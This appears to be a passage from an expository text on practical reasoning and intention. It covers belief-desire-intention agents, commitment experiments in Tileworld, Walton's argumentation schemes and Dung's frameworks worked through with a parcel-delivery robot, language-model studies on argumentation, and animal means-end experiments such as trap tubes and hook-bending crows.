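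The last step of the loop could save the robot a wasted trip. If a cleaner unlocks Room 12 while the robot is on its dock, and the door reports this, the program can drop the unlocking and therefore the trip to the drawer for the key. The STRIPS monitor would have sent the robot for the key anyway. If the drawer is empty, the program drops the plan to fetch the key, but the robot still needs a way into the room, so the program looks for another plan, such as calling the caretaker.

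Rao and Georgeff let designers choose how firmly an agent commits. A blindly committed robot ignores any news that conflicts with its plan. A single-minded one gives up when it believes the plan can't succeed, and an open-minded one also gives up when its desires change, for instance if the sender cancels the delivery. At Sydney, the agent that set the landing order was single-minded. A change in the wind did not by itself make it recalculate. It kept to its order until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive at its assigned time.

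Running the full theory would have required proofs that no computer can be guaranteed to find, so the working system is simpler and stores only plain facts about the present. The robot can record that the key is in the drawer, but not that it is either in the drawer or in the cleaner's pocket. The robot also doesn't work out that a key would open the door, because the programmer who wrote the plan has already done so. The system is closer to Block's lookup table than STRIPS was, although it can combine its plans in ways nobody wrote down.

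### Persistent goals and side effects

The loop drops an intention when the agent has carried it out or can't do so. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) made conditions of this kind part of the definition of intention. They define an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent pursues until it has achieved it, knows it is impossible, or no longer has the reason for it. The last condition covers cases like the cancelled delivery, where a robot without it would keep looking for a key to a room it no longer had to enter. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), they offer such principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

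A theory of intention must not imply that agents intend every side effect they foresee. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. Cohen and Levesque's logic captures three roles that Bratman gave to intentions, and the pain plays none of them. She doesn't look for ways to make sure that the filling hurts. She can accept an anaesthetic, which an intention to be in pain would rule out. And if the filling turns out to be painless, she doesn't ask the dentist to try again.

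Rao and Georgeff deal with side effects by representing each attitude as a set of possible worlds. The woman's belief worlds are the ones she thinks might be actual, and in all of them the filling hurts. In one version of their logic, her intention worlds only have to overlap with her belief worlds. The filling can therefore be painless in some of her intention worlds, so she does not intend the pain.

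This version still has odd results, because its agents intend everything that follows logically from what they intend. A robot that intends the parcel to be in Room 12 also intends that either the parcel is in Room 12 or the building is on fire, even though it would make no sense for the robot to look for a means to that.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld in 1990 to test designs like these. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by putting tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before thinking again, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment could be effective.

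Pollack repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (1994), using a richer Tileworld where agents also had to refuel and could earn more by matching tiles to holes. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. Each combination was run 51 times for 80,000 time units, where one unit is the time the agent needs to move one square. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. The *t* statistic, which compares a difference with the random variation around it, was 1.1 at the slowest rate (1), 7.0 at a rate of 20, and 0.7 at the fastest (60).

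The advantage also grew and then shrank as the world sped up. According to Pollack, few new options come up in a slow world, and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, stopping to think does more harm. But in a very fast world the agent can complete only a few tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does serious harm too.

Bold agents can also do worse than cautious ones. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge ran agents on a grid where they only had to reach holes, in 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move. This probably helps explain why Pollack's committed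 agent never fell behind, since thinking used up time in that experiment. Pollack's agent was also less rigid, because it could still reconsider, though it seldom did.

Schut and Wooldridge's own agent set its level of commitment as it went along. It kept going as long as

distance to its target < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

If the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, it continues towards a target four squares away but reconsiders one seven squares away. When planning took no time, this agent outperformed both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent and made far fewer moves. But Schut and Wooldridge had given it the rate at which holes appear, which an agent outside a simulation would have to find out.

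These results support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can do better by sticking to plans it would have changed on reflection. They also show that the benefit depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes.

### Whether a stack item is an intention

The item "Unlock Room 12" on the robot's stack does most of what Bratman says an intention does. It starts a search for means, it can exclude conflicting options if the program has a suitable filter, and it stays in place until something removes it. Rao and Georgeff's program can also suspend a stack until some condition holds. So the robot that decides at nine to fetch the key at four has a state that a desire and a belief did not supply. If an intention is just a state with this role, the robot has an intention.

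Calling part of a program an "intention" does not make it one. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" and then credited the programs with understanding and goals. He suggested replacing such names with meaningless labels like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The stack does fairly well on this test, because a relabelled item would still start the same searches and block the same options. But the program would also run the same way if "Room 12" were a meaningless label. The robot's sensors and motors, and the programmer who set them up, connect the item to a particular room.

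A further doubt is whether the norms in Bratman's account apply to robots. A person who plans to be in two places at noon has made a mistake that they can recognise and correct. A robot with a crude filter might also schedule two conflicting deliveries for noon, but the mistake may be the filter designer's. This doubt is weaker if the robot can detect the clash and drop one of the deliveries.

Bratman thinks that different standards may suit people and machines. If a woman stops to think and sees that changing her plan would be better, even allowing for the drawbacks of changing it, it would be odd for her to keep to it because the habit of keeping to plans usually has good results. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called a similar attitude to moral rules "rule-worship". Bratman therefore judges people by their habits only when they have not stopped to think. He conjectures that this restriction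 may be unnecessary in designing a planner with limited resources, where the designer can choose whichever policy works best overall.

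## Practical arguments that can be defeated, from 1990

The belief-desire-intention agents of the 1990s chose among plans that a programmer had approved in advance, so they rarely had to evaluate whether a plan was a good idea. People who propose a course of action usually have to answer objections, some of them unforeseen. In 1990 the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton published a pattern for practical reasoning whose conclusion is reasonable until somebody raises an objection that nobody can answer. Computer scientists later built formal systems that calculate which proposals can be defended against the objections to them.

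### Why deduction fits badly

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, start from an example of Kenny's. A man has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train would get him there, so he decides to catch it. He could accept both premises and still reasonably decide not to take the train. A friend might offer him a lift, he might have something better to do that afternoon, or the fare might be so high that the trip is no longer worth it. Kenny had already found that an added goal can cancel a practical conclusion. A better means or a bad side effect can also cancel it.

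One response is to strengthen the premises. John Searle considered a version in which the agent wants the end "all things considered" and the means is the best one, all things considered, but it did not satisfy him. Atkinson and colleagues object that nobody has the time or information to consider everything. They also argue that finding out what is best is a large part of practical reasoning, so the answer cannot be a premise. A belief-desire-intention program avoids the difficulty only because its designer has limited the plans, checked their side effects and decided how to rank the results.

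They also point out that practical reasoning differs from reasoning about facts. Two people with complete information could rationally hold only one set of beliefs, but they could still rationally choose different goals.

### Walton's scheme

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument that comes with a list of critical questions. Walton's 1996 scheme for practical reasoning has one version for necessary means and one for sufficient means. The second runs as follows:

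1. *G* is a goal for agent *a*.
2. Doing action *A* is sufficient for *a* to carry out *G*.
3. Therefore, *a* ought to do *A*.

The critical questions are whether there are other ways of achieving *G*, whether *A* is possible, whether the agent has other goals to consider, and whether *A* has other consequences that matter. The premises create a presumption in favour of *A*, which stands only as long as the questions people raise have satisfactory answers. If Anscombe's man has already taken a vitamin pill, the question about alternatives defeats the presumption that he should eat the tripes.

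In *Evaluating practical reasoning*, Walton later replaced the 1990 scheme with two, one purely instrumental and one that takes values into account. A critic can attack a premise, attack the link between premises and conclusion, or give a counter-argument. In the parcel case, "the key is not in the drawer" attacks a premise. "The porter could take the parcel in" weakens the link between the premises and the conclusion, "fetch the key". "Entering would ruin an experiment" is a counter-argument because it supports the opposite conclusion.

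### States, goals and values

Atkinson and colleagues thought that Walton's word "goal" covered too much. In their example, someone in Liverpool catches the 1.30 train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave for Australia. The answer to "is there another way?" depends on what the traveller is trying to achieve. If the goal is to be in London by 4.30, the traveller could drive. If it is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow airport. If friendship is what matters, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

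Their own scheme separates these. In circumstances *R*, the agent should do *A* to reach new circumstances *S*, which realise goal *G* and promote value *V*:

| Part | In the parcel case |
|---|---|
| *R*, the present circumstances | Room 12 is locked and the key is in the drawer |
| *A*, the action | Fetch the key and enter |
| *S*, the resulting circumstances | The parcel and the robot are in the room, and the door is open |
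| *G*, the goal | The recipient has the parcel today |
| *V*, the value | Reliable service |

The new circumstances include things that nobody wanted, such as the open door, and the goal picks out the part that somebody did want. With more parts there is more to question, and Walton's four questions become sixteen. Atkinson and colleagues imagine one agent trying to persuade another, so they treat each question as a possible attack:

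| Critical question | An attack on the delivery |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The key is not in the drawer |
| Would the action have these results? | The key no longer fits the lock |
| Would the results achieve the goal? | The recipient is working from home today |
| Does the goal promote the value? | The recipient asked for the parcel next week |
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? | The porter could hand the parcel over |
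| Does the action rule out another that would promote some value? | The robot would miss an urgent delivery upstairs |
| Does the action have a side effect that harms some value? | Entering would ruin an experiment |

An attacker can simply deny a claim, or can also say what is true instead, for example that the cleaner has the key. Atkinson and colleagues built a Java program and a web forum in which people could argue about proposals in this way. The questions help people find out whether they disagree about the facts, the effects, the goal or the value. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) later added a way to record that two agents disagree about what would count as achieving a goal.

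### Which arguments survive

The list of attacks does not settle what to do, because an attack may itself face an attack. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed how to calculate the outcome while ignoring what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework is just a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Dung then defines the following:

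- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- An argument is **acceptable** with respect to a set if the set attacks everything that attacks the argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and every argument in it is acceptable with respect to it.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is as large as possible, meaning that adding any further arguments would make it inadmissible.
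- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it.

In a finite framework, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying a function *F*, which returns every argument that a given set defends. The first round gives the arguments that nothing attacks, the second adds the arguments that the first group defends, and so on until the set stops changing.

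Take three arguments about the parcel. *Key* is the argument for fetching the key and entering. *Experiment*, the argument that entering would ruin an experiment, attacks *Key*. *Noon*, the argument that the experiment ended at noon, attacks *Experiment*. *Key* does not attack *Experiment* in return, because wanting to deliver a parcel is no evidence that the experiment is safe. The calculation goes:

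*F*(∅) = {*Noon*}

*F*({*Noon*}) = {*Noon*, *Key*}

*F*({*Noon*, *Key*}) = {*Noon*, *Key*}

The robot should therefore enter. Now add *Porter*, the argument for leaving the parcel with the porter. The robot needs only one of the two plans, so *Porter* and *Key* attack each other. The results at each stage are:

| Arguments | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| *Key* | {*Key*} | {*Key*} |
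| *Key*, *Experiment* | {*Experiment*} | {*Experiment*} |
| *Key*, *Experiment*, *Noon* | {*Key*, *Noon*} | {*Key*, *Noon*} |
| *Key*, *Experiment*, *Noon*, *Porter* | {*Noon*} | {*Key*, *Noon*} and {*Porter*, *Noon*} |

In the last row, *Noon* still defeats *Experiment*, but nothing breaks the tie between the two plans. The grounded extension therefore contains neither plan, and each preferred extension contains one. If the experiment were still running, *Noon* would be missing and *Experiment* would defeat *Key*. The only grounded or preferred extension would then be {*Experiment*, *Porter*}.

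### Sceptical about beliefs, credulous about actions

Ties also arise in reasoning about facts. In a standard example that Dung uses, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. A sceptical reasoner, who follows the grounded extension, draws no conclusion. A credulous one, who may adopt any preferred extension, accepts one of the two conclusions. It would be unreasonable to choose arbitrarily whether Nixon was a pacifist, but a robot must choose between the key and the porter to get the parcel off its dock.

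In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken therefore proposes using both methods together. In his example, a lecturer named John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk that day in a remote town. He can get there by car or bus but cannot work on the way. He has no reason to prefer one desire to the other, so he may choose either. His friend Bob then tells him about a railway line, and he could work on the train. Another friend, Mary, warns him of a strike, but Bob doubts there will be one. If John has no reason to trust one friend more than the other, he should not plan on the train just because it would be convenient.

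Prakken's procedure first discards every argument attacked by an argument about the facts, unless the grounded extension defeats the attacker. It then finds the preferred extensions of the remaining arguments. Suppose, leaving the experiment aside, that the cleaner reports that the key is in the drawer and the caretaker reports having taken it home. A wholly credulous robot could choose to believe the cleaner and set off for the drawer. Prakken's procedure discards both reports and the plan that depends on the key, leaving only the plan that involves the porter. If the robot could confirm the cleaner's report, both plans would survive, and it could pick either.

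In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon have an agent resolve uncertainty before it chooses an action. This order is simpler, but Prakken objects that an agent's goals often determine which facts are worth settling. For example, John has no reason to think about railway strikes unless he is considering giving the talk.

Bench-Capon objected that an agent whose every option rests on a disputed fact could not rationally do anything. One answer is to assign probabilities and calculate which action has the best expected result. Prakken replies that people often don't know the probabilities, and that John would still have to reason about whether the train will run. Another answer is to show the user all the defensible options, but Prakken thinks this blurs the difference between a dispute about the facts, which John can settle by telephoning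 the railway company, and a tie between two good plans, which needs no further inquiry. The telephone call also weakens Bench-Capon's objection, because it is an option that doesn't rest on the disputed fact. Similarly, the robot that doesn't know where the key is can still drive to the drawer and look.

### Planning on the assumption that nothing interferes

Dung's method needs a complete list of the attacks, which a planner may be unable to produce. The American philosopher John Pollock, who built a reasoning program called OSCAR, argued against ordinary planning algorithms on this basis. A partial-order planner looks for every threat, meaning every step that would undo something another step needs. It can do this only because its operators list everything they change.

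Pollock (1998), in *The logical foundations of goal-regression planning in autonomous agents*, argues that an agent in a complex environment cannot rely on being able to compute the threats to its plans. Whether opening the door of Room 12 would spoil an experiment might depend on the light, the draught and what is on the bench, and no add or delete list covers all of that. An agent that had to rule out every threat before adopting a plan might never adopt one. Pollock's agent assumes that it can combine its plans for different parts of a goal unless it has a reason to think otherwise, and it withdraws the combined plan if it finds such a reason. It may therefore act on a plan whose flaw it would have found with more thought.

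For similar reasons, Pollock holds that agents should look for good plans and replace them when they find better ones, rather than aim for the best possible plan. There may be no best plan, and a real agent could not find it even if it existed.

### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

Another way to deal with ties is to decide beforehand which kinds of consideration win. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Conflicts can arise within one component or among two, three or all four, which makes fifteen types. In an example involving all four, a researcher intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel. She is obliged to keep costs down, so she may have an expensive flight or a good hotel but not both, and she knows that the secretary has booked the expensive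 flight.

Beliefs always win, because an agent whose desires overruled its beliefs would be guilty of wishful thinking. This leaves six possible orders, and the order determines the type of agent:

| Order, strongest first | Type of agent |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Stable and social |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | Stable and selfish |
| Beliefs, obligations, then intentions and desires in either order | Social |
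| Beliefs, desires, then intentions and obligations in either order | Selfish |

The program starts from its observations and draws every conclusion it can from its beliefs. It then applies one rule from the next component, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and repeats. It skips any rule that contradicts what it has already accepted. Suppose the parcel robot intends to charge until one o'clock, has an obligation to deliver waiting parcels by noon, and believes that it can't do both. A stable, social robot first accepts that it will charge until one, infers that it will miss the noon deadline, and skips the obligation. A robot that puts obligations before intentions accepts the delivery first and gives up charging until one.

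Some conflicts only become clear once the agent has worked out a whole course of action. In one example, Al has promised incompatible favours to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he decides to help Chris instead. The duty to tell Bob doesn't exist until Al makes that choice, but Al should consider it when deciding, because Bob may take the news badly. The full version of the program therefore constructs several complete outcomes before choosing one.

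In the simple version, every rule in one component outranks every rule in a weaker one, regardless of how important the individual rules are. A social robot would therefore break off the most urgent thing it wanted to do in order to fulfil a trivial obligation.

### Weighing the values

The main criticism of argumentation schemes is that they list which considerations to look for but not how much each one matters. Before the parcel calculation began, someone had to decide that *Experiment* defeats *Key*, and so that the experiment matters more than a prompt delivery. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, criticises Walton's approach more broadly, judging it partly by how well it leads people to justified opinions.

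Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, which Atkinson and colleagues use to filter an agent's options, make these decisions explicit. Each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails for anyone who ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacker. Suppose the experiment is still running. The head of the laboratory, who ranks research above reliable service, concludes that the robot should stay out. A delivery manager with the opposite ranking agrees that entering would ruin the experiment but still concludes that the robot should enter. The framework shows that they disagree about how to rank the two values, but it takes their rankings as given.

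Other researchers try to do some of the weighing inside the system. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, find the best way to reach a goal by combining the arguments that bear on each option. Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, uses schemes to derive preferences from goals and obligations, so that people can argue about the preferences too. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) adds weights to a formalism of this kind, though somebody still has to choose them.

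Another reply is that the criticism asks for too much. *A dialectical profile for the evaluation of practical arguments* (2014) holds that critical questions should make the process of deciding more rational, but need not produce the most rational decision. Atkinson and colleagues likewise follow Searle in thinking that a ranking more often results from practical reasoning than precedes it. This reply suits a committee, whose members can work out their priorities as they argue, but it is less help to a robot acting alone, which needs a ranking from its designer. Atkinson and colleagues themselves criticized belief-desire-intention agents for depending on preferences fixed in advance.

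### Schemes and language models

Language models can now supply the objections that earlier systems needed people to provide. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions about arguments. One prompt gave a model the definitions and question templates for the schemes in a text and asked for questions suited to that text. Another told a model to act as a strict, sceptical judge and pick the best three. *TRACE* (2026) proposes checking the commitments of software agents in a similar way, because identifying the scheme also identifies the questions to ask.

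*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) had nine models defend their verdicts on 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the argumentation scheme behind each verdict and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. Two judge models then scored the answers. Value-based practical reasoning was the main scheme in about 72 per cent of the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts and 67 per cent of the justifications they gave afterwards. These shares may be lower elsewhere, because the dilemmas were chosen for their ambiguity, which invites weighing values.

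About 18 per cent of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion. The rate ranged from 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also the two judges. Models that failed usually hedged and seldom contradicted themselves. It is debatable whether hedging should count as a failure. Walton's questions are meant to make people withdraw or qualify weak conclusions, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot separate justified qualifications from evasive ones. Every model used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent in the reasoning to 16 per cent in the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how much the models had reasoned from consequences.

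Calculating which arguments survive is a separate skill. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,440 problems, most of them using grounded extensions, and checked the answers with a program. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent completely. On problems that required the status of several claims, like a larger version of the parcel table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 34.2 per cent completely. Partial correctness may not be enough for a robot, since one wrong status could send it into the wrong room.

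Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model on such problems, raising the share it solved completely from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. It improved far more at changing a set of arguments to make a claim win or lose (from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent) than at analysing a given set (from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent). On another test, it almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence warranted it, before or after training.

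A model can instead leave the calculation to a program, but this does not always help. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) asked models to judge the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. Models answering directly were right 74.38 per cent of the time. An existing method, which had the model generate arguments for and against each answer and then computed their strength, scored only about 65 per cent. Han and colleagues' own method generated arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and started from a second model's estimate of the answer. It scored 78.41 per cent, but the second model alone scored 76.99 per cent, so the arguments added little. In separate fact-checking tests, they let more credible evidence attack less credible evidence that contradicted it, and filtering the evidence with the grounded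 extension beat ordinary retrieval in all six settings. Both sets of tasks are about facts rather than choices of action, so they test only the sceptical half of Prakken's proposal.

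## Animal tool use and tests of means-end understanding

Animals cannot answer critical questions about what they do, so psychologists must infer from behaviour whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. During the First World War, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched captive chimpanzees on Tenerife stack boxes to reach fruit that hung too high for them. Köhler credited them with insight, but they might have found the solution by trial and error or combined tricks they already knew.

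Robert Epstein and colleagues later got pigeons to do much the same. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, describe how the pigeons learned in some sessions to push a box to a green spot on the floor, and in others to climb onto a fixed box and peck a key that looked like a banana. Epstein then removed the spot and put the box some distance from the banana. The pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked, although nobody had taught them to push a box towards a banana. Pigeons that had learned only to push, or only to climb, never did this. Psychologists use the term chaining for stringing together acts that were learned separately, and someone who saw only the final performance could not tell chaining from a plan.

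### Testing for belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for intentional action in an animal. The action must depend on a belief that it will bring about the outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. This belief and desire are close to Davidson's two states, but an experimenter can change each of them and see whether the behaviour changes too. An animal can fail such a test because it lacks the belief or the desire or, as *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* points out, because it cannot combine them.

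Outcome devaluation changes the animal's desire for a reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it is full, then offers the lever and the chain without rewarding either action. A rat that presses for the sake of the pellets should now prefer the chain. Comparing two actions rules out the possibility that the rat presses less just because it is sluggish after a large meal. The experimenter withholds the rewards because the rat could otherwise press, get a pellet it doesn't want, and learn from that to stop.

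Contingency degradation changes the belief. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how far an outcome depends on an action:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenter also gives it a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it does not press, ΔP falls to 0. A pellet follows pressing as often as before, so a rat that merely repeats whatever came before a reward should keep pressing, whereas a rat that presses in order to get pellets should stop, because it would get just as many without pressing.

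In practice the two tests take weeks. The rats in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* had one lever for grain pellets and another for sweetened condensed milk, and on average one press in twenty delivered food. After a first round of devaluation, the researchers switched which lever gave which food for five days, then devalued each food again. A rat that no longer wanted milk now had to avoid the lever that used to give pellets, so it would press the wrong lever if it still believed in the old arrangement. The researchers then restored the original arrangement for three days and spent ten days degrading the contingency for one lever only.

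Rats can pass a devaluation test early in training and fail it later. In 1982 Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others 500, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with sickness. Afterwards the first group pressed less, but the second pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Many studies have replicated this, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts. The usual explanation is that with enough practice the sight of the lever comes to trigger the press directly, whether or not the rat still wants the food, though the movement looks the same as it did early in training.

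An animal that keeps pressing may also still want the food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that many devaluation treatments are too weak. In one experiment, smokers had a cigarette just before the test and still made more than 40 per cent of their responses for cigarettes, but they knew the craving would return. A correct belief doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. After contingency degradation, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may know that an action no longer makes a difference but keep doing it.

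### The trap tube

Tool use is harder to test in this way because so much depends on what the animal understands about the tool. In the trap-tube task, food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a small trap below a hole halfway along its floor. The animal can get the food out by pushing it with a stick from one end, but pushing from the other end drops it into the trap.

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials, three were still at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95 per cent of the last 60 trials, but by following a rule of putting the stick into the end farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle of the tube. When the experimenters moved the trap off-centre, so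 that following the rule could push the food into it, Rb succeeded only a fifth of the time.

Two chimpanzees did better in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995). When they were also given the off-centre tube, one made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were not relying on distance. The results suggest some understanding of what the stick does to the food, though both animals could have used the distance rule until it failed and then quickly learned another.

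Experimenters also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat above the food and could not catch anything. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would stop avoiding it. A chimpanzee named Megan, who had solved the ordinary tube, still pushed from the far end in 39 of 40 trials. The researchers who tested her concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

College students do the same thing. Ten of them pushed a chocolate sweet out of an opaque pipe and avoided every working trap that could be avoided. When the traps were upside down and the sweet was nearer one end, they pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials. When the sweet was exactly in the middle, they chose each end equally often, so they were probably just taking the shorter push. In a related task on paper, 19 students chose between two rakes for pulling in a reward, one on a side with a hole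 outside the reward's path. Fifteen or more chose the side without the hole, and most explained that this made losing the reward less likely. Someone who understands gravity may still prefer to keep food away from holes. The inverted tube is a poor control because avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage.

### Changing the apparatus

A better test changes the apparatus so that an animal following the wrong rule loses the food. Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, used a tube with two traps, only one of which worked. Seven of eight rooks solved it quickly, and all seven still succeeded when the traps looked different. The researchers then gave the seven two more tubes that had no visual feature in common with each other and the earlier ones. Six failed. The other solved both, but a single bird's success is only suggestive.

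New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, did better but still failed one version of the test. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which three of six crows learned to pull food out of a trap tube. These three still succeeded after the experimenters removed irrelevant cues, such as a blue rim around the hole. They also passed the inverted test and solved a table with a hole in it, which looks nothing like a tube. But they failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and so could trap the food. They seem to have learned that food is lost at holes, but not that it is lost because it falls and something catches it.

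Taylor relates this to Daniel Povinelli's hypothesis that chimpanzees notice regularities but do not reason about unobservable causes such as gravity and force. A second set of experiments also fits this hypothesis. Crows that had learned to push down a platform with their beaks would drop objects onto it when it was out of reach, but they did not prefer heavy objects to ones too light to push it down. Taylor still thinks it too early to say that crows can't reason about unobservable causes, partly because in another experiment they judged the weight of objects by watching them move in a breeze.

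Povinelli's question is also more demanding than the one about means and ends. If a crow wants meat, believes it will lose the meat by pulling it over a hole, and therefore pulls the other way, it has reasoned from an end to a means, however crude its belief about holes. Likewise, the parcel robot doesn't need to know how a lock works to fetch the key. Heyes and Dickinson require a belief about what the action will bring about, but that belief can be shallow or false.

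Failing a tool task may not show a lack of understanding either. Some apes that could not solve the trap tube by pushing the food avoided the trap when they could rake the food towards them, and they did so only when the trap worked. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that moved food through a maze with their fingers partly planned several moves ahead, while apes that had to use a tool never learned to avoid the traps. The tool users may have found it too hard to keep track of both the tool and the food.

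### Betty's hooks

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty became famous for making a hook. She and a male were choosing between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a pipe. After the male took the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik then gave the birds only straight wire and reported the results in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with a straight wire. Betty's only known experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

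Researchers caught Betty in the wild when she was a juvenile, and nobody knew then that wild crows bend their tools. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked sticks, and ten of the birds bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Betty may have been following a routine that crows apply to any pliable stick. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood what the hook was for. They suggest that a simple control, a task in which the wire did not need bending, would have helped.

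Two details suggest that Betty was not just following a routine. In all but one of the trials, she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average, before she bent it. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she worked with aluminium strips, which required new movements. Some of the strips had to be straightened instead of bent, and she modified these appropriately in four of five trials. There were few trials and she improved with practice, but a habit of bending would not have straightened the strips. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, human children fail the hook task up to the age of five, and most succeed only at about eight, long after they can reason about means in other ways.

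### Using one tool to get another

In *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) reported that crows used a short stick to get a longer one, even though the longer stick wasn't food. They took this as a sign of reasoning by analogy, arguing that the birds had applied what they knew about getting food to getting tools.

Wimpenny and colleagues put several tools out of crows' reach and away from the food. In the hardest condition, a crow had to use a short tool to get a medium one, the medium one to get a long one, and the long one to get the food. Four of seven crows solved this repeatedly. Experience made a large difference. In the first experiment, three crows had already picked tools out of the tubes that held them with their beaks, and these crows used one tool to get another from their first trials. Three without that experience did so in only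 four of their first 20 trials and got no food. The successful birds were not probing at random, but Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of human-like planning.

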